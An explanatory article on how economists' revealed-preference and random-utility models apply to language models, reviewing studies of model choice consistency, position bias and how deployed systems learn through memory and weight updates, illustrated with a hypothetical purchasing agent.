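# How the revealed preferences of deployed AI systems change as they learn

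## What are revealed preferences, and how does an AI system learn after it is deployed?

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what an agent chooses. The idea comes from the economics of consumers, and researchers now apply it to language models, the text-trained AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems make consequential choices, such as which task to start, which tool to call or which seller to pay. They also change after release as conversation, stored notes and user feedback accumulate, so a system that ranked one option first in March may rank it second in June. Economists have mathematical models of how choices change as an agent learns, but whether AI systems fit those models is an empirical question.

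Suppose a company connects a language model to its ordering software and tells it to buy one machine part every week. This purchasing agent can choose between two suppliers. Supplier X is cheaper, but supplier Y delivers on time more often. A few days after each order, the agent sees whether the delivery came on time. For months it buys mostly from X, and then it starts buying mostly from Y.

### From choices to a ranking

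The agent's menu is the set of options open to it at one choice. Most weeks the menu is {X, Y}, but in a week when a third firm makes an offer, it is {X, Y, Z}. The agent's history consists of its menus so far and the choice it made from each. The history does not include the delivery record, which the agent sees but an outsider with only the order book does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest rule for inferring an agent's ranking of options from its past choices: X is at least as good as Y if the agent picks X from some menu that also contains Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, with no reference to mental states. Economists continued to infer preferences from choices but mostly didn't accept his definition.

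The method only works if the agent's choices are consistent. The standard condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that an agent that picks X when Y is available must never pick Y over X from any menu that offers both. The purchasing agent violates this by making opposite choices from the same menu. The axiom makes no reference to time, so an observer who pools the whole year has to call the agent inconsistent, while one who splits the year at the switch finds two roughly consistent rankings. But an observer who can split the record anywhere can make any sequence of choices look consistent, so a theory of changing preferences needs a rule for which splits are legitimate.

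Menus can also carry information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visitor who stays for tea at a friend's house, but hurries home on the next visit when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor leaves because of what the new option reveals about the friend, not because tea has become any worse. Similarly, a bid from Z at half the usual price might change the purchasing agent's opinion of X.

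### Utility, lotteries and expected utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If every option led to one certain outcome, only the ranking of the numbers would matter, but deliveries are uncertain. Economists call an option with several possible outcomes and known probabilities a lottery. An order from X is similar, but the agent has to rely on its own beliefs about the probabilities. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

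Suppose an on-time delivery from X is worth 10 points, lateness costs 10, and Y's higher price costs 2. The agent believes that X delivers on time 90% of the time and Y 95%. Then:

- X is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.
- Y is worth 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × (−2) = 7.5.

So the agent buys from X. If lateness instead reduced an outcome's value by 50 points, perhaps because a missing part stops a production line, X would be worth 5 and Y 5.5, so the agent would buy from Y. Its beliefs and its ranking of the four outcomes (X on time, Y on time, X late, Y late) would be unchanged. Choice under uncertainty therefore requires utilities whose differences are meaningful. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 showed how to construct them.

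A single order therefore depends on both a utility and a belief. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives the example of a man who leaves his office for Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has it and the office does not. The trip makes no sense if either the desire or the belief is missing.

### Stated preferences, and what the word "preference" commits one to

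When someone asks the purchasing agent which supplier it prefers, its answer is a stated preference, which may not match the orders it has placed.

Stated and revealed preferences are easy to confuse in language models, because a model's choices are also text. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, distinguish them by whether the choice has consequences. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to name its choice and then carry it out. In one experiment, the options were two versions of the same job, one twice the size of the other. At equal output length, most models picked the shorter version more often when the job was tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures) than when it was creative (writing metaphors or crossword clues). Wang and colleagues say that an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which a model was told that it controlled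 a runaway trolley, did not measure revealed preferences, because the model had no good reason to believe the trolley existed.

That seems the right place to draw the line, though the design is weaker for models than for people. Experimenters make human subjects live with their choices so that they have a reason to answer carefully. It is unclear whether a language model is any worse off for doing a tedious task. The design does establish that a model's conduct matches its choice, which is most of what matters for a purchasing agent, because the company pays for the orders it places.

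None of this requires a claim about experience. Wang and colleagues use "preference" for a disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status. Philosophers disagree about how much more the word should mean. Behaviourists treat preferences as redescriptions of patterns in behaviour. Mentalists treat them as real states that cause behaviour. Dietrich and List defend the mentalist view for economics, comparing preferences to electrons, which nobody observes directly either. They argue that a theory can be about more than its evidence, as when archaeologists use pots to develop theories about the societies that used them. Mentalists of the kind the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes would still deny that the purchasing agent has preferences, because they think machines, like plants and institutions, have no states of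 mind, even though their behaviour may fit a ranking. Functionalists would say the agent has preferences if the best theory of its behaviour needs them.

The dispositional sense of "preference" is enough to record what a system chooses, but not to explain why its disposition changed. To say that a purchasing agent now expects worse of X, or that it now puts less weight on price, we need to treat belief and utility as separate quantities, and the order book records neither. We can posit both without assuming that the agent is conscious. Doing so is justified if they predict its choices from menus it has not yet faced.

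### Three routes by which a deployed system learns

A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text in its input, so learning has to change one or the other. In practice, a system can learn in three ways, by changing the weights or by using either of the two methods products have for adding past information to the input.

The **context window** is the text that a model can take in at one time. If the purchasing agent's input includes a log of the last ten deliveries, its next choice can reflect them even though its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. All current chatbots and agents can learn this way, but the effect ends with the session unless something saves the text.

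Software can give a model memory between sessions by storing notes outside it and placing some of them back in the context window later. The consumer products of late 2026 rely heavily on this. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes by topic during a chat, so if a user mentions a moved deadline, the next conversation starts with the new date. Memory is on by default for free and paid individual plans. Users can read the notes, edit them, pause the feature or erase everything. Deleting a conversation does not delete the notes Claude made from it, so someone trying to reconstruct why the system made a choice may find a note but not the conversation it came from.

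ChatGPT has moved from taking notes on request towards writing its own, in steps that OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes. In April 2024 users could tell ChatGPT to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that writes notes from past chats without being asked. A third version, released in June 2026 according to the technology site Thurrott, also revises notes as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the inputs as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region.

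The closest match to the purchasing agent is Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for developers. It stores agents' memories as files that developers can export and manage (*Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*). In May 2026 Anthropic added a research preview of a scheduled process, also called dreaming, that reviews past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and rewrites the memory (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Developers can apply the changes automatically or check them first. For the purchasing agent, this could turn records of thirty deliveries into one line saying that X has become unreliable. The line is handy, but it leaves out the number of late deliveries, which a sensible learner would want to know. An agent that reads it next month can't tell whether it is based on three late deliveries or fifteen.

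**Weight updates.** The third route changes the model itself. Continual learning, the practice of updating a model's weights repeatedly while it is in use, is still the exception. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and says that deployed models do not learn from their users. For weights, that is a fair description of most chatbots. OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user has left the relevant setting on, but the improvements appear only in a later model.

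The coding company Cursor, by contrast, keeps training its coding model Composer on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method, which uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor also trains Tab, its autocomplete model, on which suggestions users accept and reject. It calls this approach unusual because most providers release a new model only every few months.

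Similar tools are spreading to business customers. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that Microsoft's Foundry platform now lets experts rate and comment on records of what an agent did, feeds those ratings into an improvement loop, and offers reinforcement learning on a customer's own data for supported models. Developers can choose whether to use these tools, so we can infer little from their release about how many deployed agents learn this way.

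What a system has learned is easier to inspect and undo when it is stored in memory than when it is stored in weights. If a bad note about X is steering the purchasing agent, someone can find the note and delete it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing the same lesson from the weights to brain surgery, and adds that nobody knows how to do it reliably. A note also usually stays with one user or organisation, whereas an updated model like Composer applies what it learned from some customers to all of them.

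### Four reasons why the agent may switch

Back to the order book, and the move from X to Y. At least four quite different things could have produced it.

The agent may have **new beliefs about the suppliers**. Suppose it put X's chance of delivering on time at 90% because nine of X's ten deliveries had been on time. After two late deliveries, the record is nine out of twelve, so the estimate falls to 75% and X is worth 7.5, the same as Y. After a third, the record is nine out of thirteen, X is worth 6.9, and the agent buys from Y, although its utilities haven't changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this doxastic preference change, from the Greek for belief. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model of it, an agent that comes to accept a proposition adopts the preferences it already had conditional on that proposition, and its valuation of complete states of the world stays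 fixed.

Or it may have **new tastes**. If the beliefs stay at 90% and 95%, but Y's higher price lowers its value by 0.4 points instead of 2, Y is now worth 9.1 and X is worth 9. This can happen without any delivery going wrong. Weight updates are an obvious way for tastes to change. For example, Jackson and colleagues found that Composer at one point began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward never penalised code that it did not write.

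In principle, we can distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in tastes by changing the menu of options. Suppose supplier Z is never late but adds twice as much to the price as Y does. Under the original utilities Z is worth 6, so the agent ranks Y (7.5) above it. Bad news about X doesn't affect that ranking, but the new taste, under which price matters a fifth as much, raises Z to 9.2 and puts it above Y. A change of belief about one supplier should affect only comparisons that include that supplier, while a change in the weight on price should affect comparisons wherever prices differ.

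George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in information, prices and incomes could explain habits, fashions and even addiction without any change in preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this covers every case, because formal models of belief-driven change are quite restrictive. This restriction matters for the purchasing agent. Someone can always invent a belief that would justify buying from Y, but a learner responding to the evidence should not hold that belief if X's deliveries have been punctual all year.

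Third, the agent may have **a new view of what its user wants**. Its aim is still to buy what the company would want bought. At first it gives a 90% chance that the company minds Y's extra cost by the original 2 points, and a 10% chance that the company does not mind at all. The expected penalty is 1.8 and Y is worth 7.7, so the agent buys from X. Then a manager complains about idle machines and never mentions the budget. The 90% falls to 20%, the expected penalty falls to 0.4, and Y's value rises to 9.1. These are the same figures as in the change of taste. Adding Z does not distinguish the two cases, because its penalty shrinks in the same proportion. The agent's choices from any menu of suppliers would be the same whether it minds the price less or thinks its user does.

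Finally, the switch may be **noise**. Language models usually draw their output at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same model with the same input can choose X today and Y tomorrow. An agent that picks X with probability 0.8 every week will still buy from X six times or fewer in about one of every eight blocks of ten orders. Economists commonly describe such choosers with the random utility model, in which utility varies from draw to draw. Irrelevant features of the input can also affect the choice. On one set of questions, six of the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested favoured one position on the page so strongly that, between equally attractive options, they would choose the one in that position about three times in four or more. An ordering system that began listing Y first could therefore shift such an agent's purchases without changing its beliefs or tastes.

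## How are a model's preferences measured at one point in time?

To tell whether an agent's preferences have changed, an observer has to know how much its choices vary when its preferences stay the same. This is easier to measure for a language model than for a person. A researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't affect later ones, and count the answers. The researcher can then use a random utility model to estimate utilities from those counts.

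### Random utility models

In a random utility model, each option's utility is the sum of a fixed part and random noise, which is redrawn for every choice. The agent picks the option with the highest utility. How often it picks X over Y depends on the gap between their fixed parts and on how much the noise varies.

Two versions are common, and they differ in the shape of the noise. In the **logit** model the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. If v(X) and v(Y) are the fixed utilities and τ is the scale of the noise, then

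P(X) = exp(v(X)/τ) / [exp(v(X)/τ) + exp(v(Y)/τ)]

Each extra option adds one term to the denominator. The formula for two options is the Bradley–Terry model. The purchasing agent originally valued X at 9 and Y at 7.5. If τ = 1, it buys from X with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%.

In the **Thurstone** model the noise is Gaussian. Each option has a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and

P(X) = Φ( [μ(X) − μ(Y)] / √[σ²(X) + σ²(Y)] )

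where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the noise has the same standard deviation as in the logit example, about 1.28 points, the agent buys from X 80% of the time. So for a single pair the shape of the noise hardly matters. The Thurstone model is useful because each option can have its own variance, which allows for options that an agent ranks erratically.

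In both models, choices reveal utilities only relative to the noise. If every utility and the noise scale double, every choice probability stays the same. An agent that starts to pick X more often may therefore value X more, or it may just have become less noisy.

The logit model also predicts that adding an option to a menu doesn't change the odds between the existing options, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds of X against Y are exp([v(X) − v(Y)]/τ), or about 4.5 to 1 here, and this formula includes no other option. If supplier Z, worth 6, joins the menu, X's probability falls to 79% and Y's to 18%, but the odds between them stay at 4.5 to 1. Other random utility models can lack this property, but they all meet a weaker condition, that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. This holds because the new option is chosen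 only in draws where it has the highest utility, and the choice in every other draw stays the same.

### Why a language model's output rule is a logit model

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each score by a setting called the temperature, taking the exponential, and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. This is the logit formula, with scores as utilities and temperature as the noise scale.

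Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that softmax sampling is exactly equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by the temperature τ, to every token's score u and picking the token with the highest total. For a fixed value of the noise on token i, that token is picked if every other token's total is lower. Because the draws are independent, the probability of this is a product of Gumbel probabilities. Each has the form exp(−exp(−ε)), so the product simplifies to one exponential of a sum. Averaging over the noise on token i then gives its softmax probability, 1/K, where K is the sum of exp([u(j) − u(i)]/τ) over all tokens j.

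If the purchasing agent's score is 2.5 for the label "X" and 1.0 for "Y", it picks X 95% of the time at temperature 0.5, 82% at 1 and 68% at 2. Adjusting the temperature therefore changes the agent's purchases but not its utilities. For open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, a researcher can also read the scores directly. Economists who study people have to estimate utilities from choices and assume how the noise is distributed.

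The theorem is weaker than it sounds. Any set of positive probabilities can be written as the softmax of some scores, so no single menu could contradict it. The network computes new scores for every input, and nothing in its design guarantees that X will keep its lead over Y when the list is reordered or Z is added. Buchanan and Foster rightly treat whether it does as an empirical question. Their result is also limited to single-token answers. When a model reasons in writing first, its scores at the moment of choice depend on what it has just written.

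### Outcomes, tasks and investments

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the largest set of options in *Utility Engineering*: 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 AI models to compare pairs of these states, presenting each pair in both orders, usually ten times each. They then fitted a Thurstone model to the answers to estimate each state's utility. An algorithm chose further pairs that looked close in utility or that included rarely compared states. The larger the AI model, the better the fitted utilities predicted its answers to pairs left out of the fitting.

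The fitted utilities can reveal trade-offs that a direct question would miss. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But these are stated preferences, since the outcomes were hypothetical. They are moderately linked to other behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

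Besides tedious and creative jobs, Wang and colleagues, whose 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, had each model choose between questions to answer, in 900 pairs across ten categories, and between professional assignments, in 720 pairs across nine sectors of the economy. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for an option's position on the page. Nearly every model's favourite category was what the researchers called leisure, made up of questions written to draw out the kind of text that models produce when told to write whatever they like. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements ranked near the bottom. A model's top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 points apart on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 600 points, a model would choose its favourite 97% of the time. Models agreed closely about categories of question (the median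 rank correlation between two models was 0.79) and less about sectors (0.53).

Buchanan and Foster used investments, which let them control exactly what separates one option from another. Twelve models, none of which reasoned before answering, chose between portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The fitted utility was the expected return minus β times the sum of the variance and the squared return, so a higher β means more aversion to risk. Every model was risk-averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. (They also trained chosen values of β into one model.)

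A choice between two portfolios illustrates that range. One has a 12% return and a 25% standard deviation, and the safer one has an 8% return and a 10% standard deviation. With the fitted values, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B picks the riskier portfolio about 66% of the time and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B about 43%. The two models prefer different portfolios, but neither preference is strong.

### Separating preferences from beliefs

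When a portfolio's returns are stated, private beliefs have little effect on the choice, but the purchasing agent's orders depend on both its beliefs and its utilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs and utilities separately in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients. In one conversation they asked for the probability of a disease, and in another they asked whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer. They then fitted a logit model to find the disutilities of a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

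For example, suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed case 4 and a deferral 0.5. At a 30% probability of disease, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best. At 60%, the expected loss for diagnosing falls to 0.4, so diagnosing is best. If a researcher knows the probability the model assigned to each patient, they can infer the ratios between the three losses from its decisions across many patients.

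The fitted costs, combined with the models' own probabilities, matched 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. The costs the models reported when asked matched 24% to 60%. This is good evidence for measuring preferences from choices rather than self-reports. The fit itself is less impressive, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, which is easy to match.

When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the prompt, the models deferred less and the implied cost of deferral rose, even when the number was the model's own estimate from the other conversation. If the number had changed only the models' beliefs, then replacing the old beliefs with the true probabilities and keeping the fitted costs should have predicted how much each model's decisions improved. The correlation between the predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the predictions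 also allowed the costs to change.

So an intervention on beliefs can look like a change of taste. For example, a purchasing agent may have already worked out that a supplier delivers on time 90% of the time. If purchasing agents behave the same way, this one could still appear to care more or less about lateness after its software starts to print "X: 90% on time" beside the supplier's name.

### Rankings are mostly consistent

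Buchanan and Foster scored each of their twelve models on six tests of consistency. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability falls on the answers offered | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.00 for all |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the choice passes through indifference | 1.00 for all |
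| Transitivity | A model that favours A over B and B over C favours A over C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse portfolio leaves the odds between the others unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The perfect scores on monotonicity are unsurprising, since one portfolio is better on both of the numbers shown. Transitivity is a harder test when the options have little in common, and on that test the results of Mazeika and colleagues are stronger evidence. Their largest models produced a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) in less than 1% of triples, whereas choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce one in a quarter of them.

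In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) collected 60,000 choices from ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3, using gambles from experiments on transitivity in people. Because the models answer at random to some degree, they used two probabilistic definitions of transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. The mixture model assumes that the agent draws a complete ranking at random before each choice and follows it.

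An agent's usual choices can form a cycle even if its ranking is consistent at every moment. Imagine an agent that is equally likely to wake up with the ranking X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X or Z-X-Y. It picks X over Y on two days out of three, Y over Z on two out of three, and Z over X on two out of three. A random utility model can therefore produce a cycle, though a logit model with fixed utilities can't. Song and colleagues compared transitive models with one that had no such restriction, and found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11 of 600 comparisons. All 11 came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

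Passing these tests means that some utility function describes the choices. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that this function need not be a good one. For example, a purchasing agent that always favoured the most expensive supplier would have transitive preferences.

### Position on the page

The reflexivity scores are much worse. When GPT-4o saw the same portfolio twice, once as option A and once as option B, it put more than 99% of its probability on one label. Even the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, split its probability 58 to 42 on average.

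Researchers can remove a constant bias of this kind by showing each menu in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose the purchasing agent scores X 2.5 above Y when X comes first, but only 0.5 above Y when Y comes first. The average, 1.5, is X's lead on merit, and the remaining 1.0 is a bonus for whichever supplier comes first. Buchanan and Foster applied this correction before scoring the models on transitivity, monotonicity and continuity, so the good results in the table describe preferences with position bias removed. A deployed agent usually sees its menu in only one order, so its choices may still reflect that bias.

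Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that has to answer "A" or "B" expresses indifference by giving the same letter in both orders, so they don't regard order effects as a defect in its preferences. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it took the money in both orders when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Averaging over the two orders counts "always A" as a 50–50 split, and this made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

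That explanation works for close calls, but some biases are too large for it. On professional assignments, Wang and colleagues estimated a bias of 964 Elo points for Llama 3.3 70B, which gives the first option odds of 257 to 1 over an equally attractive second one. A model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question were typically only 600 or so points apart, so if the bias expresses indifference, the model is indifferent about nearly everything. Reasoning seems to reduce the bias. On the same assignments, it averaged 101 points for models that could reason before answering and 417 for those that didn't.

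More capable models may seem more consistent partly because they have less position bias. Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices, without correcting for this bias, and found that more capable models produced fewer of them on the questions (a correlation of −0.67 with a general capability index). Excluding the six most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.60. On the professional assignments, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

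### Options that should not matter

None of the twelve models fully passed the test of independence of irrelevant alternatives. GPT-4o scored 0.30, which is equivalent to the odds between two portfolios being multiplied or divided by about 5.6 when a clearly worse third one is added. The purchasing agent's odds are 4.5 to 1 in favour of X, so a shift of that size could raise X's share of the orders that go to X or Y from 82% to 96%, or lower it to 44%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' ranking of options is fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is unstable, and that this instability affects choices mainly when two options are close.

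They also suggest that this failure and position bias have a common source, because models that do badly on one test tend to do badly on the other. Their scores support this only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.24 between the two tests across the twelve models. Gemma 2 9B treats identical options almost equally (0.80), but adding another option badly disrupts its choices (0.33). Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows the reverse pattern (0.00 and 0.80).

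A failure of independence rules out a logit model with stable utilities, but another random utility model might still fit. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, tested the whole family at once. They built 8,807 menus from 18 Apple Watches: every pair, every triple and 3% of the menus of each larger size. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each chose from every menu 2,000 times, with the watches in random order. They then tested whether any mixture of fixed rankings could reproduce all the choice frequencies. Because 18 watches have about 6.4 quadrillion possible rankings, much of the paper is about making this test computationally feasible.

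No random utility model could produce the choice frequencies observed for either AI model. Chang and colleagues measured the distance from those frequencies to the nearest ones that a random utility model could produce. It was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 14.8) and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash (5.5 to 9.0). Each distance pools discrepancies from thousands of menus, so we can tell which AI model is further from fitting a random utility model, but not how often either makes an inconsistent choice. The test used more than 17 million answers per AI model, so it could detect quite small departures.

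Position bias could produce such a failure by itself, even with the order shuffled. Suppose a model slightly prefers watch A to watch B, but is drawn more strongly to whichever comes first. When only A and B are offered, each comes first half the time, so A wins 50% of the choices. Now add watch C, which loses even when it comes first. A wins when either A or C comes first, which is two-thirds of the time. Adding C has increased A's share of the choices, which cannot happen under any random utility model.

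### The baseline for a later shift

All of this variation occurs in models that learn nothing between trials. Rewording a question adds more. When Buchanan and Foster rephrased their question without changing the portfolios, Qwen 3 8B's transitivity score fell from 0.96 to 0.90 and its reflexivity score rose from 0.01 to 0.12. Andrews recommends giving a model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, because its answers as an economist need not agree with its answers as a shopper. A difference between the preferences measured in March and in June is evidence of learning only if the researcher held such features of the prompt fixed or the difference is too large for them to explain.

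The order of the list alone could make the purchasing agent seem to have changed. If X leads Y by 1.5 on merit and whichever is listed first gets a bonus of 1.0, the agent picks X for 92% of orders when the software lists X first and 62% when it lists Y first.

The same bias can hide a real change. An agent that gradually comes to favour Y must at some point value the two suppliers almost equally, which is when position has the most influence. After three late deliveries the agent valued X at 6.9 and Y at 7.5, so its ranking had already reversed. But it would still place about 60% of its orders with X if X were at the top of the list, compared with about 17% if Y were.

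## How can changing utilities be inferred from a sequence of choices?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the purchasing agent, and 500 buy from X in March and 500 in June. Each copy may have a stable taste and have bought from the same supplier both times, or every copy may pick at random. An observer can't distinguish these cases from the monthly totals, but can do so by knowing what each copy bought in both months and having a model of how utility in one month relates to utility in the next.

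### The dynamic random utility model

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, provide a very general model of this kind. Utility follows a random process, U₀ in the first period, U₁ in the next and so on, and each value may be correlated with earlier ones. With two periods it works like this:

1. The agent faces menu A₀. It knows its current utility U₀, which the observer doesn't, and picks the option p₀ with the highest U₀.
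2. The observer records the menu and the choice. The pair (A₀, p₀) is the agent's history.
3. Utility moves to U₁. The agent faces menu A₁ and picks the option with the highest U₁.
4. The observer groups agents by history and counts how often each group picks each option from A₁.

The model predicts those counts with a conditional probability:

P(picks p₁ from A₁ | picked p₀ from A₀) = P(p₁ has the highest U₁ in A₁ | p₀ had the highest U₀ in A₀)

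With more periods, the observer conditions on every earlier choice.

The options are lotteries, which the agent ranks by expected utility. An option can also determine the next menu, as when a one-year contract with X removes Y from next month's choices. Frick and colleagues put almost no restriction on how utility changes over time. It can drift slowly, flip every month or never change. It can also include momentary noise that is unrelated to the next period's noise.

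### Why a past choice predicts the next one

In an example from Frick and colleagues, people who voted Republican in 2016 were more likely to vote Republican in 2020 than people who had voted Democrat. This is because political preferences tend to last, and the first vote need not have influenced the second.

The same thing can happen with purchasing agents. Suppose half the copies of an agent favour supplier X at first and half favour supplier Y. Each copy buys from the supplier it favours and keeps that preference from one order to the next with probability 0.8, regardless of what it buys. On the second order, 80% of the copies that first bought from X choose X, compared with 20% of those that first bought from Y. This is history dependence, a difference in present choice probabilities between agents with different histories. It arises here because the first order reveals which supplier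 each copy already favoured, even though no purchase changed any copy's preference.

Sorting the runs by their first choice becomes less informative over time. Of the runs that chose X first, 68% chose it two orders later and 61% three orders later.

Noise also weakens the prediction. If each run buys from its favourite only 90% of the time, the split at the second order is 69% to 31%. Older choices then help predict the next one, because a single order no longer proves which seller the run prefers. A run that has bought from X twice buys from it a third time with probability 72%, compared with 62% for a run that bought from Y and then X.

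We can also describe a run in the original example as keeping its taste with probability 0.6 and otherwise drawing a new one at random, which half the time is the same as before. Frick and colleagues call this a sticky process, and it corresponds to an old definition of brand loyalty in marketing. They assume that the next taste depends only on the current one and that the mix of tastes in the population stays constant. Under these assumptions, apart from special cases, only a sticky process guarantees that a run that chose an option is at least as likely to choose it later as a run that chose something else, for every later menu that adds no new options. In a sticky process, a run that abandons its taste is no more likely to move to a similar taste than to a very different one, so tastes that drift gradually can fail this test even though they persist.

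### Selection or causation?

The gap between 80% and 20% could have another source. Perhaps buying from X makes an agent favour X.

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations for why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later. In true state dependence, an otherwise identical person who had not been unemployed would have had better prospects. In spurious state dependence, past unemployment merely identifies people who were always more likely to lose jobs. The difference matters for policy. The economist Edmund Phelps had argued that reducing unemployment now would also reduce it in the long run, because fewer people would lose work experience. In a rival model by Francis Cripps and Roger Tarling, past unemployment had no such effect, so a short-term policy would bring no lasting benefit.

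Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls, where drawing red means that the event occurs. If people own urns with different mixtures and put each ball back, past draws predict future ones because they are evidence about the mixture. If everyone starts with the same urn but each red draw adds more red balls, drawing red makes later red draws more likely. Heckman also describes urns whose contents are partly replaced at random after every draw, whatever its colour. A draw then predicts later ones less well the further away they are, as in the example of the runs with a 0.8 chance of keeping their taste.

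A researcher can separate selection from causation by randomly assigning each run's first supplier. The runs assigned to X and those assigned to Y then have the same mix of preferences, so under pure selection both groups choose X half the time at the next order, with no gap between them.

Now suppose each purchase also changes preferences, so that one in ten of the runs that would otherwise have favoured the other supplier at the next order instead favours the supplier it just bought from. The table shows the share of runs that buy from X at the second order, first for those that started with X and then for those that started with Y.

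| | Runs choose their first supplier | A coin chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases change nothing | 80% and 20% | 50% and 50% |
| Purchases win over one in ten | 82% and 18% | 55% and 45% |

The two cases look almost identical in the ordinary order book, where the gaps are 60 and 64 points, but they are easy to tell apart under random assignment, where the gaps are 0 and 10 points.

Heckman could not assign jobs at random, so he used the work histories of married women and a statistical model of their unobserved differences. Among women past their childbearing years, past employment made present employment more likely, but methods that controlled poorly for unobserved differences greatly exaggerated the effect. Modelling each woman as having a permanent tendency to work plus random noise was not enough, because the unobserved differences faded over time. Anyone analysing the logs of many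 customers' agents would face the same problem. If they assumed that each agent had one fixed taste, they would still attribute to past choices some of what was due to differences between the agents.

In the basic model of Frick and colleagues, which allows only selection, utility may change for any reason except the agent's own past choices. This excludes habit, where consumption changes later utility. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example of habit in which consuming more today changes what the same future consumption is worth. The model also excludes learning by trying, where the agent gets information about an option by choosing it.

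The purchasing agent learns by trying, because it sees deliveries only from the supplier it used. It would fit the basic model better if it received a monthly table of every supplier's record, regardless of what it had bought. Frick and colleagues also extend the model to cases where the agent learns by trying. In the extended model, the history records what the agent received as well as what it chose. For the purchasing agent, that means adding the deliveries to the order book.

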